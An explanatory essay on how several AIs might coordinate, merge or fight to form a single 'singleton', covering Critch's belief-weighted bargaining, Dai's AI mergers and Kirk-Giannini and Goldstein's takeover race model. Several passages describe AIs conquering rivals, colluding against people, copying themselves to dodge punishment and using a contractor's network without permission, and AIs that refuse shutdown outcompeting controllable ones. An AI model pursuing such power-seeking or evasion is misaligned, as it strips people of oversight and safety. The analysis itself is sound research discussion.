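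His example is a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green. Bob has the opposite beliefs.

If the robot always divides the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. Suppose instead that it gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, Bob thinks green is 90% likely, and each values the whole cake at 30, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to an equal division.

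A robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed weights after seeing the cake couldn't carry out this policy. If Alice's share of the weight was above two thirds, she would get the whole cake whatever its colour. If her share was below one third, Bob would get it all. Between those values, the robot would always divide the cake equally. At exactly one third or two thirds, it could choose between two of these options, but Alice and Bob still couldn't both expect 27.

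The weights therefore have to depend on what the robot sees. Before it sees the cake, the weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expect has one part for red and one for green. The part for red is

w₁ × P₁(red) × U₁ + w₂ × P₂(red) × U₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to red, and U₁ and U₂ are their payoffs from what the robot does if the cake is red. The robot can choose what to do for each colour separately, so if it sees red, it should maximise this part. With equal starting weights of 0.5, the new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Equal weights have become 9 to 1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

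Critch's theorem extends this to any number of steps. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it always maximises a weighted sum with two features:

1. The machine estimates each party's payoff using that party's own beliefs.
2. Each party's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability that the party gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine did.

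A second, independent event with the same probabilities would change the weights from 9:1 to 81:1 if Alice was right again, or make them equal again if Bob was right. The calculation resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it also changes whose goals the machine serves. If the parties share the same beliefs, they always give the same probability to what the machine observes, so the ratio of the weights stays the same and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum as a special case.

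The weights shift whenever the parties disagree about what the machine will observe, but a small shift may not change the machine's actions. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the new weights would be 60 to 40 and the robot would still divide the cake equally. Betting the whole cake would be worthwhile only if each were more than two thirds sure.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a simple program of this kind on a grid with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that moves would fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the program first headed for the second party's goal. Each success cut that party's weight, relative to the first party's, by a fifth. After eight successes, that relative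 weight was about 17% of its original level, and the program turned towards the first party's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight fell to zero because that party had considered failure impossible.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from the disagreement. Critch points out that this assumption is unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't. Alice might then do better by learning from Bob before betting against him, and she could offer him some of her starting weight in return for the information.

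### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both expect 27 from betting on the colour, but they can't both be right. One will get 30 and the other 0, whereas an equal division gives them 20 each. If p is the true chance that the cake will look red, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. The bet is worth more than 20 to Alice only if p is above two thirds, and to Bob only if p is below one third, so no single probability makes it better than an equal division for both.

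Dai's safe has the same problem. At most one of the guesses can be correct, so if the AI that opens the safe keeps the contents, trying both guesses yields at most 3 in total, while the other uses of the two dollars would yield 4. Both AIs would rather try, but the successor with averaged beliefs refuses, and its total is higher than theirs would be.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreements give a planner no reason to act. In his example, the people of a small country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the country's traditional way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The other wants to preserve that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious because the two groups disagree both about what the bridge will do and about what would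 be good.

He argues that a planner that respects people's preferences should also consider their reasons. When the reasons conflict, the planner can't adopt both sets, so unanimous support for the bridge doesn't settle whether to build it. The planner might still decide to build it after working out which group is right.

Mongin connects this argument with a theorem about planners with one set of probabilities and one set of payoffs. Suppose the parties disagree about both, and the planner must prefer whatever they all prefer. Under some technical conditions, the planner must copy one party's probabilities or one party's payoffs. If it must also prefer an option whenever one party prefers it and the others are indifferent, no such planner can exist. Dai's difficulty with the safe is therefore an example of a general problem.

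Critch avoids this result by letting the machine use two sets of beliefs. Mathematically, it acts as if a hidden coin toss had determined both how the world works and whose goals are right, so evidence for Alice's view of the world also counts as evidence for serving Alice. Critch acknowledges that this reading is unnatural, because the colour of a cake doesn't make Alice's wishes more important than Bob's.

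The other solution is to stop requiring the planner to respect every unanimous preference. Mongin says most writers on the theorem favour this. He considers a rule that avoids the contradiction by counting a unanimous preference only if the parties agree about both what is likely and what is good. But if the planner itself maximises expected payoff, the rule also requires it to accept any judgement of probability that all the parties share, even if that judgement is wrong.

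His example is an urn with few white balls, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Each then separately reports the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even (0 or 2). Someone who drew white says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black says 90%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the correct answer is 100%, but a planner that averaged their answers would get 10%.

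If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the correct conclusion themselves. Sharing information can therefore remove some of the disagreements that lead to bets. Mongin cites Aumann's result that people who start with the same probabilities and know each other's current probabilities can't keep disagreeing. If people still disagree after sharing everything they know, they must have started from different assumptions, as in Dai's example of the safe.

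Agreement about beliefs may still not be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), which studies people with imprecise probabilities, traces earlier impossibility results of this kind to spurious unanimity. But it also proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when everyone starts from the same set of possible probabilities.

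Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, while the other wants the opposite. Each considers the effect it likes more important, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks the planner still shouldn't simply endorse it.

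This case is much less troubling than a bet, because both groups know what they will get and neither will turn out to have been wrong. People often make deals for different reasons, as when a seller wants money and a buyer wants a house. A planner that refused to honour such agreements would block much useful trade. The objection is strongest when the parties would no longer agree if they had the same beliefs.

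Bets may also be worth honouring if doing so gets the parties to cooperate. Critch worries that two countries might each build their own powerful AI, and neglect safety in the race, because they can't agree on a joint one. Each country will judge a joint AI by its own beliefs when deciding whether to join. If the AI ignored those beliefs, the countries might turn it down and end up in an arms race that harmed them much more than a bad bet would.

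A planner that is already in charge doesn't need to attract the parties in this way. If it can forecast better than they can, it could share its forecasts and let them reconsider. If they still wanted to bet, the planner would have to decide whether to respect their choice or protect them from a loss it expects.

### When the loser wants to leave

A bet that both parties like in advance may lose its appeal to one of them once the result is known. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove the same theorem and suggest that making such bets explicit could help people negotiate contracts, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

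The losing party may object to the result. If the cake looks red, Bob can say that he gave this a 10% chance, so seeing it happen doesn't prove his beliefs were unreasonable. He may still expect to predict later events better than Alice, yet the machine now gives her nine times as much weight.

In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues estimated how the losing party would see its prospects at each step by running 100 simulations from each position, using that party's own view of the world. When moves always succeeded, the second party stayed optimistic until the program turned away from that party's goal, and then its expected reward fell sharply. When the first move failed, the first party lost hope at once. The researchers suggest that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment shows when that temptation would arise, but not whether the parties would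 act on it, because they had no way to end the cooperation.

If the machine can't stop the loser from leaving, it has to limit the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a quarter of the cake at 10 and three quarters at 25, and the loser could get 10 by breaking the agreement. The loser of a bet for the whole cake would leave, because staying would yield 0. But if the machine gave three quarters to the winner and a quarter to the loser, the loser would have no reason to leave. Each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 in advance, compared with 27 from a bet for the whole cake and 20 from an equal division.

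A singleton that could hold both parties to the larger bet would therefore raise what each expects by 3.5. But their actual payoffs would total only 30, compared with 35 under the smaller bet and 40 under an equal division, so stronger enforcement would leave them with less in total even though both prefer it in advance.

The parties might also try to influence the result. If Alice could reach the cake before the robot saw it, she would have reason to colour it red. Critch and Russell acknowledge that parties usually still live in the same world as the machine that serves them, and leave this problem to later research. Parties may also lie about their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get without a deal, so the planner again faces the problem of private information.

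### Pareto-optimal by whose beliefs?

When the parties disagree about the facts, whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on whose beliefs the planner uses and when it judges the result. The table compares splitting the cake equally with the bet for the whole cake. The third column uses the beliefs of a planner that considers red and green equally likely.

| Policy | What each party expects by its own beliefs | What each gets on average by the planner's beliefs | What Alice and Bob get if the cake is red |
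|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Bet on the colour | 27, 27 | 15, 15 | 30, 0 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to the equal division, so the equal division is not Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs. The bet is not Pareto-optimal by the planner's beliefs, under which the equal division is better for both. Once everyone knows the colour, both results are Pareto-optimal, because neither Alice nor Bob can get more cake unless the other gets less.

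Critch's theorem uses the first standard, which suits an AI that the parties are deciding whether to build, because each will join only if the arrangement looks good by its own beliefs. The second standard suits a planner whose job is to improve the parties' lives, whether or not they agree with its forecasts. Mongin describes a school of economists with a similar view, who respect unanimous preferences about outcomes but not about uncertain prospects, and have the planner combine the parties' payoffs with its own probabilities. He complains that they don't say where those probabilities should come from. A singleton might have excellent forecasts, but the parties would have to trust it to use them honestly.

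None of these standards determines the starting weights. Critch notes that a policy of serving only the first party is Pareto-optimal, though two countries would be unlikely to agree to it. The planner therefore has to check what each party could get without a deal. In the ultimatum game, weights alone either leave every split tied or give everything to one party. Critch suggests changing the payoffs slightly so that each extra unit counts for a little less. The weights could then produce a particular split, but someone would still have to decide which one.

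## How one AI could come from many

The comparison so far assumes that the singleton is already in charge when a game begins. If several AIs come first, a singleton can arise only if one of them defeats the rest or they form it together. Forming one together involves all three games. Each AI might prefer to keep its own resources while the others hand theirs over, as in the prisoners' dilemma. The AIs also have to hand their resources to the same successor, which is a coordination problem, and divide the gains, as in the ultimatum game.

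### Merging instead of trading

Dai compared AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they keep paying for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some deals because each has private information. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own goals instead of the owners'.

Dai thought AIs could merge without lasting agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that maximised a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and assets to it. They would need to verify the new AI only once, during construction, which he thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton.

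The AIs can design the successor so that neither loses by transferring its resources, whatever the other does. If only one transfers its resources, the successor uses them just as that AI would have, and if both do, it carries out the joint plan. This successor is a permanent version of the mediator that resolved the prisoners' dilemma.

But AIs that can verify a new machine together may not need to merge to make their promises binding. Each could rebuild itself while the other watched, and they could then use programs that cooperate conditionally, like those in a program equilibrium. Merging would still save them from bargaining over every new deal.

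Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so. He called such groups "borgs" and noted that they might stop combining when only two were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party. Those two could still build a successor together if each could inspect the work without outside help. Otherwise, the two most powerful groups would remain separate, with nobody to enforce agreements between them.

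### Who gets left out

Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws, because the machines would need those laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals would not need them for that, so preserving today's laws might not protect anyone else.

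He also saw a problem for AIs that let people shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that didn't allow this. If merging gives AIs a competitive advantage, the AIs that people can control may lose out to those they can't.

In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system. A forum discussion of his essay contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view that AIs would coordinate without humans, partly because people can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. The same difficulty applies to mergers of any size, because a party that can't check the merged system has to trust that it will get its promised share.

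### Knowing what the successor wants

Dai's argument depends on the AIs being able to tell what their successor will pursue. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* supports him, saying that an AI knows for sure the goals of an AI it creates, while an unfamiliar AI's stated goals are hard to prove even if it sends its source code. One reason is that the code it sends may not be the code it runs. An answer to *How could AIs see each other's source code?* points out that which code a machine is running is an empirical fact, so an AI has to investigate it like any other.

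Today's developers don't have the certainty that the first commenter assumes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that an AI's goals emerge from a mixture of its training, instructions and accumulated memories, which no human fully controls or observes. Two AIs that trained a successor in the same way could read all its parameters and still not know what it would do with their resources.

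An AI may also have no explicit formula for its own goals, which would make a weighted average hard to define. The AIs might not need a formula if each has a network that scores possible outcomes, because their successor could run both networks and add the weighted scores. They would still have to put the scores on a common scale, and they might be unable to separate the scoring from everything else their networks do. AIs with simple, explicit goals could merge more easily and might then outcompete the others. That would make merging more common without making the resulting goals any better.

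Copies of one AI could also coordinate on a large scale without explicit goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai suggests that copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company owns now. The copies could all be loyal to one person, so nobody would have to write down what they value. This route would rely on growth instead of a merger between AIs, but it would require the copies to keep working for the same person.

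### Software that can hide

People have bodies, which makes it hard for them to escape punishment. An AI might copy itself elsewhere, break an agreement and leave the original to be punished. This makes trade between AIs riskier, which seems to favour merging. But an AI could also cheat in a merger by shutting down in front of its partner while a hidden copy kept some of its resources.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. An AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies bring in AIs from other companies. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. None of the remaining AIs accepts responsibility and some of those involved no longer exist, so a penalty could fall on the wrong AI, which wouldn't deter the culprit.

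Their solution is a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people own and AIs run. It can hold property and make contracts, and an action legally counts as the company's only if it carries the company's digital certificate. A court wouldn't need to find the particular copy that broke a contract, because it could take the company's money. The AIs running the company would want to avoid this, since they need money and computing power for whatever they are trying to achieve.

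An AI can copy its code but not its computing power, so this is a good reply to the objection. It works only if the AIs can't get enough resources outside such companies and the courts are strong enough to collect. If both conditions are met, separate AIs can make binding contracts, which weakens one reason for merging.

### Disagreement inside a singleton

Even a single AI would probably have to work through many copies. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers who train only one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times and put the copies in contact. Copies that start out identical may still want different things, for example if each cares about completing its own task or avoiding its own shutdown. In the experiments by Cobben and colleagues, copies of the same model often failed to coordinate.

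*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* is more optimistic. It describes AIs that divide and recombine, and pass on a new skill by copying the relevant part of a network, with no need for contracts. According to a reply, this may not work once AIs learn continually, because copies that learn from different experiences might change in ways that make their networks hard to combine. A singleton could reset its copies every day to keep them alike, but would then lose what they had learned.

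If the copies drift apart, the merged AI again has the agency costs that Dai expected it to avoid. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs at the top of an A-corp to run audits, monitor their subordinates and test new ones before giving them authority. Suppose two AIs lose 10 units a year by trading, and would have to spend 50 to build and verify a successor. If the successor has no agency costs, they recover the 50 units in five years. If supervising its copies uses 6 units a year, this takes twelve and a half years, and if it uses 10 or more, they never recover them.

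Bostrom similarly notes that some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether this inefficiency outweighed the gains from coordination would depend on the singleton's structure and technology, and on how serious the coordination problems were.

Competition would help keep A-corps coherent, because badly run ones would lose their resources and disappear. A singleton has no competitors to replace it if its supervision fails. Its copies could then have conflicting goals and end up in the same games it was supposed to resolve, with nobody above them to settle the conflict.

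### Threats before a merger

The AIs also have to agree on how much weight the successor gives each of their goals. Suppose two AIs would each have 40 units of resources if they stayed separate, and 100 between them if they merged. For simplicity, they bargain directly over how many units the successor will devote to each goal. The Nash bargaining solution gives each goal 50. But a commitment race could leave them with demands that no successor can meet.

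An AI can also increase its share by preparing a threat. Suppose it can spend 5 units on a weapon that would destroy 20 of the other's units if they failed to agree. If only the first AI does this, then without a merger it would have 35 and its rival would have 20. Merging would now give them a total of 95, or 40 more than they would have separately. The Nash solution divides that gain equally, so the first AI gets 55 and the second gets 40.

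If both build the weapon, each would have 15 without a merger. The merged total falls to 90, and each gets 45. The table shows the share that goes to the AI whose choice is on the left.

| Own choice | Other builds no weapon | Other builds the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Build no weapon | 50 | 40 |
| Build the weapon | 55 | 45 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma in which both AIs build the weapon and each end up with 5 less. The weapons reduce what they have to share even though neither AI uses them.

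The AIs might avoid the waste by estimating the weapons each could have built and bargaining as if they existed. In this example, they would settle on 50 each and spend nothing. But each would have a reason to exaggerate, and an AI with a real advantage might not want to reveal it if the other could then defend against it. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose could help, but an AI that could do more damage would still receive a larger share, so the incentive to become more dangerous would remain.

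They could instead agree to ignore any threat that a party developed only to improve its bargaining position. They would have to distinguish such threats from ordinary defences, and make the agreement before either had an advantage it wanted to use.

### When one AI can defeat another

A singleton could also form without any agreement. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two AIs that both want power. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is acting autonomously and can prepare an attack or a defence. The second AI begins its takeoff later, by a lag time LT. An attack takes time AT to prepare and carry out, and a defence takes DT. In the simplest version, the first AI always attacks, the second always defends, and the first wins if

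AT < LT + DT.

The length of the takeoff doesn't matter because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The second AI has its defence ready 18 days after the first AI's takeoff ends, so the attack on day 30 fails. If the lag were 28 days, the defence would be ready on day 31, and the first AI would win.

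The model can also allow for uncertainty. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag, attack time and defence time are normally distributed, with averages of 15, 30 and 3 days and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. On average, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of that gap is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days, so the first AI wins only about 0.3% of the time. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, it almost certainly wins. Nobody knows which numbers are realistic, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting the result.

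Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack. They rely on research in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender finds the attacker's flaw 1% of the time. A defender that found 95 of the flaws would stop the attack 95% of the time, so defence may gain the advantage when both sides invest heavily.

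A leader that can win may still choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, the leader compares the expected payoffs of attacking a rival and leaving it alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone 50, and a failed attack 40. Attacking is better if the chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance would have to be above one half. More rivals also make an attack less attractive. A leader with an independent 90% chance of defeating each of ten rivals would have only a 35% chance of defeating them all. It also might not be sure that it was the leader.

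### Why the leader might not make a deal

These models assume that the AIs don't bargain, although both could gain by doing so. The two AIs in the earlier example could have 100 units by merging. If a war would destroy 30 units and leave the other 70 to the winner, and the first AI would win with probability 90%, then war is worth 63 units to the first AI and 7 to the second. The Nash solution gives them 78 and 22, which is better for both.

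Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend their assumption by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who identified two conditions under which rational parties may fight instead of making a deal. The parties may have private information that they want to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Here, the second AI could pay the first to leave it alone, but the first would still gain by attacking later, and the payment would have made the first stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the first AI might keep its word if it expected to gain enough from trade.

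A jointly built successor could solve the commitment problem, because the leader would give up its separate power to attack when it transferred its resources to the successor. But the two AIs might not have time to build one. In the example with the 60-day lag, the leader can attack from day 6, while the second AI doesn't finish its takeoff until day 60 and has no defence until day 63, so the leader may have nobody to merge with for most of that period. If it waits, it loses the advantage that would have earned it a larger share.

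### What a conqueror would choose

Each AI can refuse a merger, so the terms must leave every AI at least as well off as it expects to be without one. After a conquest, the losers can no longer refuse. If the winner wants only resources for itself, it will keep all 70 units that survive the war, which is Pareto-optimal once the war is over.

A merger therefore produces a planner that weighs the parties' interests in a way they have accepted, while conquest usually produces a sole owner. Winning gives a conqueror no new reason to choose what the others would have agreed to, though it might do so if its own goal included their interests or if it had made a binding commitment beforehand that victory didn't undo.

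Voluntary merger and war lead to more similar outcomes as the AIs become more unequal. If the first AI were certain to win a war without losses, war would give it everything, and the second would gain nothing by refusing a merger that gave it nothing. Voluntary merger protects the weaker AI only to the extent that it can resist or has something to offer.

Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force is especially costly and risky when the opponents have significant power.

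### Why several AIs may remain

A leader has to keep its advantage long enough to take control. If AIs improve by training successors, and each training run takes four months, a rival that is four months behind is only one generation behind. The leader would have to improve much faster than one generation every four months to gain a decisive advantage. Improvement may also have diminishing returns. In language models, each further reduction in error of the same size has required multiplying the computing power used for training.

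The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. A cyberattack on a rival's computers might take days, but winning political influence or buying up most of the world's computing power would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

Even a lasting lead might not be enough, because weaker AIs can ally against the leader. If the leader had 40% of all resources and three rivals had 20% each, the rivals would have 60% together. They would have good reason to stop the leader from defeating them one at a time.

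The leader might still outgrow the coalition. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its AI and also train a better one. If prices stay the same, its output more than doubles. An AI that reinvested its output could gradually increase its share from 40% to more than half, after which the coalition would no longer be stronger. Falling prices would reduce this effect, and the coalition's members could pool their computing power to get the same benefit.

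The case that several AIs would remain is therefore fairly strong against a quick conquest in a close race. It is weaker against a merger, because the AIs that join to stop the leader have to share the burden and trust each other not to make separate deals. If they were very good at this, they could merge, first with each other and perhaps later with the leader, but if they were bad at it, the leader could divide them.

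Several AIs are most likely to remain if they can cooperate well enough to resist a leader but not well enough to agree on a common successor. Their ability to cooperate will probably improve gradually, so some might merge long before all of them could. This could leave a few large groups, and the last two might never find a way to merge.

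## What happens if the single AI is wrong, or is not alone

A singleton formed by merger has a goal its members accepted, while one formed by conquest has the winner's goal. Either goal could be disastrous for everyone else. Anyone who can influence whether a singleton forms therefore has to weigh the gain from better coordination against the risk that the singleton's goal is bad.

Suppose a good singleton would yield 6, the total from mutual cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma. A bad one would yield 0, and many AIs would reliably yield 4. If the singleton is good with probability p, its expected value is 6p, which is more than 4 only if p is above 2/3. With G for the value of a good singleton, B for a bad one and M for many AIs, the condition is

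p > (M − B)/(G − B).

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the answer depends on.

| Assumption | Good singleton | Bad singleton | Many AIs | Required chance that the singleton is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 6 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| Many AIs always defect | 6 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Many AIs have good contracts | 6 | 0 | 5.2 | 87% |
| Many AIs get 4, but end in disaster a quarter of the time | 6 | 0 | 3 on average | 50% |
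| A bad singleton does active harm | 6 | −10 | 4 | 88% |
| A good singleton is worth ten times as much | 60 | 0 | 4 | 7% |

The figure of 5.2 assumes that many AIs recover 80% of the difference between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, as language models did with contracts in the *CoopEval* experiments. Each improvement in contracts, mediators or bargaining methods raises M, so a singleton has to be more trustworthy to be worth the risk.

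The last row needs care because a singleton can't do better than the best joint outcome available. Anyone who says it would be worth 60 is therefore claiming that many AIs would miss nearly all the value they could have had. That might be true if they were likely to destroy each other, but the claim needs evidence about many AIs.

### Errors that nobody can correct

States can go bad too, but Bostrom points out that other states limit the damage. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, or its neighbours may intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, and technology developed elsewhere may reach those who stay. More successful societies also give reformers an example to follow. A singleton is a single point of failure because it has no rivals, and its people have no outside world to escape to and no foreign example to follow.

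A singleton needs a much lower chance of being good to be worth trying if people can replace a bad one. Suppose the payoffs of 6 for a good singleton, 4 for many AIs and 0 for a bad singleton are yearly, and the choice matters for 100 years. If people could replace a bad singleton with many AIs after ten years, they would get nothing for ten years and 4 a year for the other 90, an average of 3.6 a year. The singleton would then be worth trying if its chance of being good was above (4 − 3.6)/(6 − 3.6), or one in six. If nobody could replace it, the chance would have to be above two in three.

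Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Those technologies would also protect a bad singleton from reformers. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies. This would help it notice when a policy was failing in one region, but a bad singleton could abolish those differences. The regions could prevent that only if they could resist the agency at the top, which would then no longer be a singleton by his definition.

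When an error is permanent, waiting can be better even if the singleton passes the test. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being good. Creating it now is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 a year, slightly more than the 4 from many AIs. But if ten years of study would reveal for certain whether it was good, people could live with many AIs until then and create the singleton only if the result was favourable. Over the 100 years, that would average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4) = 5.26 a year. The advantage of waiting depends on the study being reliable and on nobody else seizing control in the meantime.

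Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* is similarly cautious. It argues that the framers of the US Constitution aimed to avoid tyranny rather than to design the best possible government. They gave institutions limited powers and set them against each other, accepting slower decisions in return for a lower risk of disaster. In the example, that means choosing a reliable 4 over a gamble between 6 and 0.

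### If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, each new AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a large population, about 10% of the AIs would be aligned, and they could advocate for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one.

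If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten independent AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But one may not be enough, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" of aligned AIs. The chance of at least two is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 7%, which is lower than the 10% chance with a singleton.

A larger population makes the result more predictable, but not necessarily better. With 100 independent AIs, people would have about a 98% chance of being safe if they needed at least 5 of the AIs to be aligned, but only about a 0.2% chance if they needed at least 20.

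The other AIs might also agree to overpower the aligned minority. If ten AIs have equal resources, nine of them could defeat the tenth and divide what it had. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and that people could do the same. This is more likely to work if the unaligned AIs disagree among themselves than if they can easily make agreements that exclude people.

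Even if the minority keeps its share, the benefit depends on how much people value having more. A guaranteed tenth of all resources and a 10% chance of getting everything are worth the same if each extra unit is equally valuable. But a tenth of an enormous economy might be enough for everyone to live well. If that tenth were worth 90% as much as having everything, it would be nine times as good as the gamble. The argument is much stronger for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive than for someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to serve human values.

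The figure of 65% also assumes that the AIs fail independently. Developers may use similar data and methods, so a flaw in one AI may appear in all of them. In the market experiments, for example, AIs from different developers colluded about as much as copies of the same model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance of at least one aligned AI then falls to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65%, or about 38%. If they always shared the same flaws, it would be 10%, the same as with a single AI.

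Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also become casualties of a long war between AIs. If one aligned AI is enough to keep people safe and the AIs are independent, many AIs are still safer than one as long as the chance of such a war is below about 85%. The threshold is that high only because a single AI is so unlikely to be aligned. If each AI had a 95% chance of being aligned, a single AI would be safe 95% of the time, and a 5% risk of war would cancel the advantage of having many.

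A small risk also adds up if it recurs every year. With a 1% chance of a disastrous war each year, the 65% would fall below 10% after about 190 years. People would face the gamble on a singleton only once.

The comparison also changes if a single misaligned AI can destroy everyone else, perhaps with a weapon that nobody can defend against. All ten AIs then have to be aligned. If each independently has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are is 35%, compared with 90% for a singleton. So the value of having many AIs depends on whether good AIs can contain bad ones. The model of attack and defence times in the previous section addresses part of that question, but nobody knows which numbers to put into it.

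### Who controls the single AI

A singleton can also be dangerous because it does what its owners want. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an AI that maximises a weighted sum of people's values. Its builders could weight everyone equally, weight people by the number of shares they own, or count only one person. Hibbard thinks a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else is a more likely threat than a war between AI and humanity.

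He calls the choice between one superintelligent AI and several "a real dilemma". Competition between several AIs would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident it would help people. A single AI would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever could influence it would be enormously tempted to abuse that power. He cites research in which people with social power sought less information about others and were more likely to stereotype them. The research studied people, so it is evidence about an AI's owners rather than the AI itself.

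Hibbard's design leans towards central control. It would observe people closely to learn what they value, and he admits that this conflicts with his somewhat libertarian instincts. But he worries that private AIs serving different owners would compete in dangerous ways, and that safety rules would be hard to enforce on all of them. He accepts that several AIs might avoid the worst outcomes by sharing their models of the world and negotiating a common goal.

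Choosing one AI doesn't ensure that only one gets built. Like Critch, Hibbard worries that rivals who can't agree on a shared system may each build their own and cut corners. He proposes that law and public opinion treat the developers as representatives of all humanity, and that their work be open to the public. The public could then find out if an AI gave most of the weight to a few owners, but would still need some power to make the owners change it.

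### When other people and AIs respond

The break-even calculation ignores how others may act before a singleton exists. Foresight Institute shares Hanson's worry that expecting a takeover could start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and adds that this could happen even if such an AI were impossible to build. If the attempt to create a singleton has a 20% chance of causing a war, with an outcome valued at 0, the attempt's expected value falls from 6p to 0.8 × 6p. The chance that the singleton is good must then be 83% to break even, up from 67%.

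People and other AIs would also respond to the AI once it was running. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of developing AI ignores this. Developers train and test a system on data that don't change in response to it, as if it were the only agent in the world. After release, people change their habits, institutions their rules, and other AIs their strategies. The patterns the AI learned may then disappear because it tried to exploit them.

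Suppose an AI runs a region's computing centres, where people have always used 100 units a year. It introduces a tax t, as a share of the price, and expects to raise 100t. But people cut their use to 100(1 − t), so the tax raises 100t(1 − t). At a rate of 50%, the AI expects 50 and gets 25. If it raises the rate to 80%, it expects 80 and gets 16.

The effect of a small increase in the tax has two parts:

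100(1 − t) − 100t.

A higher tax gains revenue from the units people still use and loses revenue because they use less. At 80%, the gain is 20 and the loss is 80, so raising the tax reduces revenue even though the historical data imply the opposite. Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation self-undermining when the change that most improves performance in training worsens it after release. They prove that this happens if others respond strongly enough and their responses harm the AI.

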